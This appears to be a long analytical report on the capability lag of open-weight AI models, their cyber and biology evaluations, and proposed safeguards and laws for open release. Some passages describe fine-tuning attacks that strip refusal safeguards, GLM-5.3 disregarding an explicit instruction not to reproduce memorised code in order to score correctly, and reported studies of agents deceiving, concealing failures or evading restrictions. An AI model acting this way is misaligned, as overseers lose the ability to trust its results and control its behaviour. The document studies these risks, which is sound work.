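The simplest method uses one index of general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind at release.

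The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, combines results from many tests using a statistical method called item response theory. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so solving a hard task counts for more. A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points above it has about a 91% chance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and level in cyber ability with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. That May, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind overall.

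*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only cyber ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that need ten years' experience. It also had models attack simulated company networks. The main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

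AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot keep to a long plan. An inability to keep to a long plan would be a more general weakness, and it matters for any definition of AGI that requires months of independent work.

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scores as high on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

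| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
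| Barry (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days |
| Raschka, at release | Amazon Ergo | General index | 175 days |

### Why the figures differ

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for the open model GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%. Two models that both answer nearly every question correctly on one test may still differ greatly on harder work, and developers can train on public questions. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of tests for the whole history of AI, because each test is a product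 of its era.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber ability, but closed models had made an unusually large jump in that time. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The model has to write an exploit for each flaw, which is a working program that takes advantage of it, and scores points for partial success. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

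Kimi K3 narrowed that gap but did not close it. In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 took over all of "The Last Ones", a simulated network, in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the successful attempt shows only that Kimi K3 can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in.

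It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, but says this does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that closed ones made that spring. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* predicts that the gap will grow to as much as nine months, because American export controls limit Chinese companies' computing and closed-model developers are making it harder to train other models on their models' answers. Those reasons are plausible, but the article treats Epoch AI's six to seven months as a gap in general ability, whereas Epoch measured only cyber ability. Raschka's figures for general ability show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 by 95 days in 2026.

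### What cyber results cannot show

AISI states that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities. One reason is that developers can train for hacking separately. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A computer can check thousands of attempts automatically, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Growing a virus in a laboratory takes days and requires a person, so developers cannot train a model on it in the same way.

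GLM-5.2's measured lag behind closed models varies by ability, at about four months for cyber work and six months overall. An open model might be much further behind in biology, or not behind at all on questions that published textbooks answer, so finding out requires testing biology directly.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were more concerned by the model's ability to turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack than by its ability to find complicated flaws.

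Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download, had similar abilities. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, cites their ExploitBench results, in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

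Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, it found several in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another experiment, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit from public information about two Chrome flaws. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. At that price and speed, an attacker could strike before slower organisations had installed the update. Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak and could be removed.

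Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its main finding has some independent support. CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far, and estimated that it trailed the leading American models by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

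Anthropic's comparison can still mislead, because by September Mythos Preview was no longer the strongest closed model. GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview on one important test, but it trails the best closed models. An open model that matches Mythos Preview in August is roughly four months behind, which is also CAISI's estimate. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar assessment.

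Z.ai's own results look even better. It reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is hard to compare with other models' scores because, according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran each task three times and counted every milestone the model reached in any run. The government testers' scores also vary with the set-up. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint one.

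Remembering code from training can also inflate a model's score. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code had helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This works less well for flaws that were in the original, so such tests probably overstate how many new flaws the model would find. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. Memory does not explain Anthropic's browser session, though, because nobody had reported those flaws before.

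### Evidence of real misuse

All these results come from controlled tests. There is less evidence from real attacks, and it is harder to interpret. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers could not have downloaded GLM-5.3 for this attack, because Z.ai had not yet published the weights. The agents may not have used an open-weight model, since an "open-source agent" can be a freely available program that directs a closed one.

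Two of the best-documented cases of AI misuse involved Claude, a closed model. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used it for much of the work in an extortion campaign and a spying operation. Anthropic could describe these cases because it keeps records of what its customers do. Nobody keeps such records for a downloaded model, so investigators have to rely on traces left on the victim's computers. A lack of reported cases is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

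Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks these records had held attackers back. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that criminals using a closed model had to keep opening fake accounts and risked revealing their targets and methods to investigators. With GLM-5.2, they could work privately on eight powerful graphics processors. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords. In the hospital example, his prediction would mean more attackers and more success for each.

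His argument gives a good reason why an open model can add risk even when better closed models exist, but it is a prediction. A reader commenting on his article was surprised that criminals had not taken up the DeepSeek V4 models, which already seemed powerful enough, and suggested that large models were still difficult to run. Price is less of an obstacle, since GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

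Defenders have used the open models too. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July attack on its servers. Nobody has weighed these benefits against the attacks precisely enough to put real numbers into the hospital calculation.

### Help with biology

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The result shows how willing the model is to answer, but not how much it would help an attacker, because the answers could be wrong or might only repeat what is in textbooks.

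A randomised trial comes closer to measuring how much language models help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who, in the summer of 2025, attempted tasks that modelled the work needed to recreate a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

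The trial had nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The models could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

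Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose ten groups a year try to start a pandemic, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a model multiplies this chance by 1.4. The annual chance that at least one succeeds then rises by about 0.4 percentage points. If a pandemic would kill ten million people, that is an expected 40,000 extra deaths a year. The numbers are invented, but they show why a "not significant" result in a trial of 153 people cannot settle whether a release is acceptable.

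The trial's participants were also all beginners. Trained biologists might gain more from a model because they can tell good advice from bad, or less because they already know most of it. The models tested were a year older than GLM-5.3. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 systems did not turn beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks, but weak evidence about later ones.

### From today's models to an AGI

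No open model described here has shown that it can run an expert project for months, as METR's definition of AGI requires. An AGI that could do this could change every number in the hospital calculation. It would supply skill that many would-be attackers lack, so more of them could try. It would also help most with long, complicated work, where current models stall and the trial found little benefit. Even if someone showed that GLM-5.3's marginal risk is low, that would therefore be a poor reason to expect a low one for an AGI.

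The lag is somewhat more informative. If the pattern of 2026 continued, open models would match the first publicly available AGI within about half a year. But the lag is measured from a closed model's public release, and a company might use an AGI privately for months before that. If the AGI sped up the company's research, a lag of the same length would also mean a larger difference in ability. At twice the earlier pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026, a four-month lag equals what used to be eight months of progress.

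There is also some evidence of models disobeying instructions. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, but no evidence that any had escaped their operators' control. Such behaviour mostly spoils tests when the system is weak, but an AGI that ignored instructions in the same way could do far more damage. The argument that an equivalent model will soon be available anyway is less reassuring here, because each additional careless user increases the chance of something going wrong.

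To show that its AGI added little biological risk, a developer would need to repeat the randomised trial with that AGI, recruiting trained biologists as well as beginners, and enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. The 2025 trial took a whole summer. Open models have recently overtaken one another within weeks, so a developer that waited for the result would probably lose its lead to one that did not.

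## Measures proposed to make open release safe

The argument against releasing an AGI's weights depends on all five of its premises, so a developer could answer it by making any one of them false for its own model. Some proposals are meant to keep dangerous abilities out of the model or to stop users from restoring them. Others would give defenders time to prepare. None would let a developer recall published weights, so they have to succeed before the first download.

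### Refusals and missing knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus usually still has the information in its weights. A model that never learned the subject can't explain it however it is prompted, although it could still be taught the subject later.

This difference matters once the weights are public, because changing a model's habit of refusing takes much less training than teaching it a new subject. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models would keep refusing harmful requests after hostile modification. All 21 failed, including five that had extra defences designed by other researchers. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 after the attacks, while its score on a general test fell by no more than a tenth.

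### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove text containing dangerous knowledge before training so that the model doesn't learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology related to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion word fragments, using the full text for one model and filtered versions for others.

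Their filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and cleared any document with fewer than two of them. This stage cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. In the strictest version of the experiment, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had not cleared, about 8% of the documents in the main part of training.

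They tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. In the harder form of the test, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but filtering had not reduced their general knowledge.

The protection then withstood 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million word fragments of relevant text. That is more than ten times what protections added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can accidentally destroy other safeguards, did not restore the missing knowledge either.

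But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions and put a research abstract containing the answer into each prompt, and the filtered models did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic stopped the models from using the supplied information, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

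O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model that needs to look up the information may add little, because a person could look it up too. This is reassuring if the system only repeats what it reads, but not if it could turn a hundred papers into a working plan.

Light filtering of training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology text in the training data for gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

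Heavy filtering of training data discards useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the documents it targeted, but only 44% of what it removed belonged in the target category. It removed over 8% of the training data, so about 4.5% of all the data was harmless text removed by mistake. The paper proposes training the model on everything but steering the dangerous knowledge into a chosen group of weights, which the developer deletes before release. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users.

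### What it costs to undo the filtering

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run of that length costs about $50 in computing, and that someone who already had suitable text could undo the protection for less than $100.

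An attacker may find the text harder to get than the computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, from a set of research materials that cost more than $200,000 to make. That collection is fairly harmless, and an attacker would probably need experts to select truly dangerous material.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of words. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights and removed virus proteins from the training data of some of them.

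Filtering became more effective as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, predictions about virus mutations improved nearly three times as much without filtering as with it, while predictions about other proteins improved equally either way. But fine-tuning restored the lost ability for no more than about $80, even in the largest model.

The cost of restoring it also rose, very roughly in proportion to the model's size. If this held up to a trillion weights, the cost would be about $16,000 to $26,000. That is a huge extrapolation in size, and also one from protein models to language models, but it suggests that size alone would not make restoring it too expensive for a criminal gang.

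Filtering could make false the premise that an AGI would give catastrophic help, but only if users could not restore the missing knowledge. The premise that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards would therefore also have to be false.

### Tamper-resistant training

Other researchers try to defeat that premise directly, by training a model so that later fine-tuning does not work. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR. During training, they simulate attacks on the model and adjust its weights to reduce

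*a* × (dangerous ability after the attack) + *b* × (useful ability lost),

where *a* and *b* determine how much each goal matters. Without the second term, the developer could get a perfect result by ruining the model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests against 26 different attacks.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and another defence called RepNoise. By then, TAR's developers claimed it could resist as many as 5,000 steps. The paper found that small changes to the original tests could make both defences fail, and that in some cases random variation between runs was enough. It also found that methods meant to erase knowledge often left it in the model, where it was easy to recover.

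Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, but they advise making narrower claims about them, as manufacturers of safes do. One standard rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools. A comparable claim for a model would specify the attacker's budget, data and skill.

Such a rating would be less useful for model weights than for a safe, because a burglar has to finish before somebody calls the police, while a person who has downloaded a model can keep trying for years. That person also needs to succeed only once, because they can then share the result.

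### Whether an AGI could work out what it was not taught

Filtering training data is based on the assumption that a model learns only what the data contains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes learned things that seemed to be missing from their training data. One possible reason is that unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents. A finer filter could remove those passages and keep the rest of each document.

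Filtering dangerous text out of training data could not prevent a model from drawing conclusions from the text that remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from separate pieces of information in their training data. The paper considers it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text in practice.

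A system that knows only the rules of chess can discover strong openings by working out what follows from each move. Reasoning alone is less effective in biology, because nobody has a complete set of rules for how a virus behaves in a human body. If filtering removed the results of certain experiments, an AGI would have to get them from somebody or run the experiments itself, which could still slow it down.

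How much filtering would slow the system down depends on how AGI is defined. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out specialised professional knowledge, so a model could count as AGI without knowing any advanced virology. A system that could manage months of expert work, as METR requires, could probably learn a missing subject the way a graduate student does. If intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently, as Chollet holds, a more intelligent system would need fewer examples to relearn what the filter removed. This would counteract the rising costs that Maiwald and colleagues found, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

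Filtering is also a poor safeguard against loss of control. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. Deceiving users is also a tendency, and a model could learn it from novels, news and ordinary business correspondence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the expert assessment that IISD covered, likewise finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

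### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If a developer cannot guarantee that a model's safeguards will hold, it can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as an attacker could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They did not do the same for self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level.

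They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, also with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model by trickery.

| | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Almost none, with general abilities largely intact |
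| Biology, against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the others |
| Biology, against open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse than human experts |
| Hacking, against o3 | No better on any test |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints |

The nonprofit SecureBio also tested the modified model on biology. On average, the model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model.

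According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model had not reached the company's "High" level of danger in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Testing only the released version of gpt-oss would have been misleading. On one set of written questions about biological threats, it scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than the human experts. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival open models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

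The study still can't show the worst that anyone will ever do with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was limited and that other kinds of further training might have achieved more. They also used the methods of 2025, and attackers will still have the weights when computing is cheaper and methods are better. A developer could allow for this by releasing a model only if it tests well below the danger level.

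The study is good evidence that gpt-oss could not give catastrophic help. A similar study might provide the same evidence for a later model, but a system that could carry out months of expert biological work would very likely fail it.

### What "no worse than existing models" permits

Because nobody can intervene after an open release, Wallace and colleagues considered what gpt-oss would add to existing technology, and gave this more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. This is a reason not to single out gpt-oss, but it is not evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous model would pass the same comparison if an equally dangerous one were already available.

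Small increases can add up here, as they could with GPT-2's staged release. Suppose a rule lets each new model score up to 5% higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best existing open model. After ten releases, the best score could be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), even if every developer obeyed the rule. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk.

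The rule would also be much harder for the first open AGI to pass than for the second. The first would have no open equivalent, so any new help it gave attackers would count as added risk. The second would be compared with the first and pass easily, so nearly everything would depend on the first publisher's decision.

### Rules for when and how to release

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment.

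| Rule | What the developer does | Premise it could defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Publishes the weights only if the model tests below a set level of danger | The model could give catastrophic help |
| Delayed weights | Announces the model and publishes the weights later | Society could not adapt in time |
| Early access for defenders | Lets chosen organisations use the model first | Society could not adapt in time |
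| Hosted research access | Lets researchers experiment on its own computers | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights |

A threshold can refer to a specific ability, such as helping a beginner to make a pathogen, which avoids the argument over what AGI means. It doesn't settle who decides, however. For gpt-oss, OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided to release the model. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues. Open releases at that level would need better safeguards, or a society better able to withstand misuse.

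Z.ai delayed a release and gave some partners early access. On 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, Axios reported. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's hacking scores and used the delay to evaluate its safety with vetted security partners. The site Noze reported in *GLM-5.3* that the weights appeared on 25 August, three days earlier than expected.

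An 11-day delay gives defenders very little time. If a software maker has a repair ready on the first day and its customers install updates once a month, on dates spread evenly through the month, only about 37% of them (11/30) will have installed it after 11 days. In practice, defenders must also use some of that time to find the flaw and write the repair. Z.ai also meant to use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's researchers found them weak and removable.

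Some defenders had much longer to prepare because Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. That model scored about the same as GLM-5.3 at building exploits, and these organisations had it for about four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. A small hospital outside the group benefited only if the companies that made its software were in the group.

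The licence did not restrict misuse, at least for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai released that model under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. Even if the licence had banned hacking, the premise that some users will try to cause harm would still hold. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

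A developer that delays a release may lose customers to one that does not. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed scheduled releases in exchange for antitrust protection. The protection could be valuable because competitors who agree on release dates may be accused of restricting competition. Defenders would also know when to expect a new model. But a fixed schedule commits developers to a release date before they know what the model can do, unless a failed safety test can postpone it. American antitrust protection would also give a Chinese developer little reason to take part.

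With hosted research access, outsiders can fine-tune a model and study its internal activity, but they take away only their results. This would satisfy a scientist who wants to know whether the model deceives its users, but not a hospital or business that needs its own copy. Hosted access avoids the danger by keeping the weights private, so it is an alternative to open release rather than a way to make open release safe.

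### The law on open weights

The European Union's AI Act exempts open general-purpose models from some of its requirements. If a developer releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information about its design and use, the developer does not have to prepare the Act's technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

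The exemption from documentation ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations for each weight and each word fragment, if the model uses all its weights every time. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion fragments of training text would then need

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵,

which is just over the limit. By the same estimate, the *Deep Ignorance* models needed less than a four-hundredth of that amount.

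The developer of a model above the limit must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether its weights are open or closed. Meeting these duties could reveal that a model would help users cause a catastrophe, but the Act does not automatically forbid publishing such a model. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the weights are open, this could stop further official downloads, but it would not retrieve the copies people already have.

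The amount of computing used to train a model is also only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models that are tiny compared with a frontier language model, yet they warn that misuse of specialised biological models could help someone design a new pathogen.

In 2026, the United States was considering opposite policies on open models. The Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*, a commentary published after the release of Kimi K3 in July, reported that the White House and Congress were discussing proposals to ban or severely limit them. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would instead direct the Department of Commerce to support the adoption and use of American open models, partly by identifying barriers.

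The bill was introduced on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). It then went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House and Senate have yet to vote on it. Helping people adopt open models would not by itself defeat any of the five premises, though it might give defenders better tools.

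Tech Policy Press' August 2026 article *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that any federal programme for assessing AI risks should cover both open and closed models. On this view, a developer should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it then publishes the weights. The article expresses hope that Congress will make such a review permanent and mandatory.

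Export controls can restrict chips and closed models that American companies offer as a service. Anthropic, for example, had to take Fable and Mythos offline because of such controls. Export controls are less effective against open weights because American export rules generally do not apply to technology that is already public. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but it exempted published weights, and the government announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

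Congress could require American developers to get permission before publishing their models. This could reduce the number of attackers with access to an American AGI, but it would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot AI. Chip controls can slow those companies down, giving defenders more time, but cannot stop people from downloading a model they have already released.
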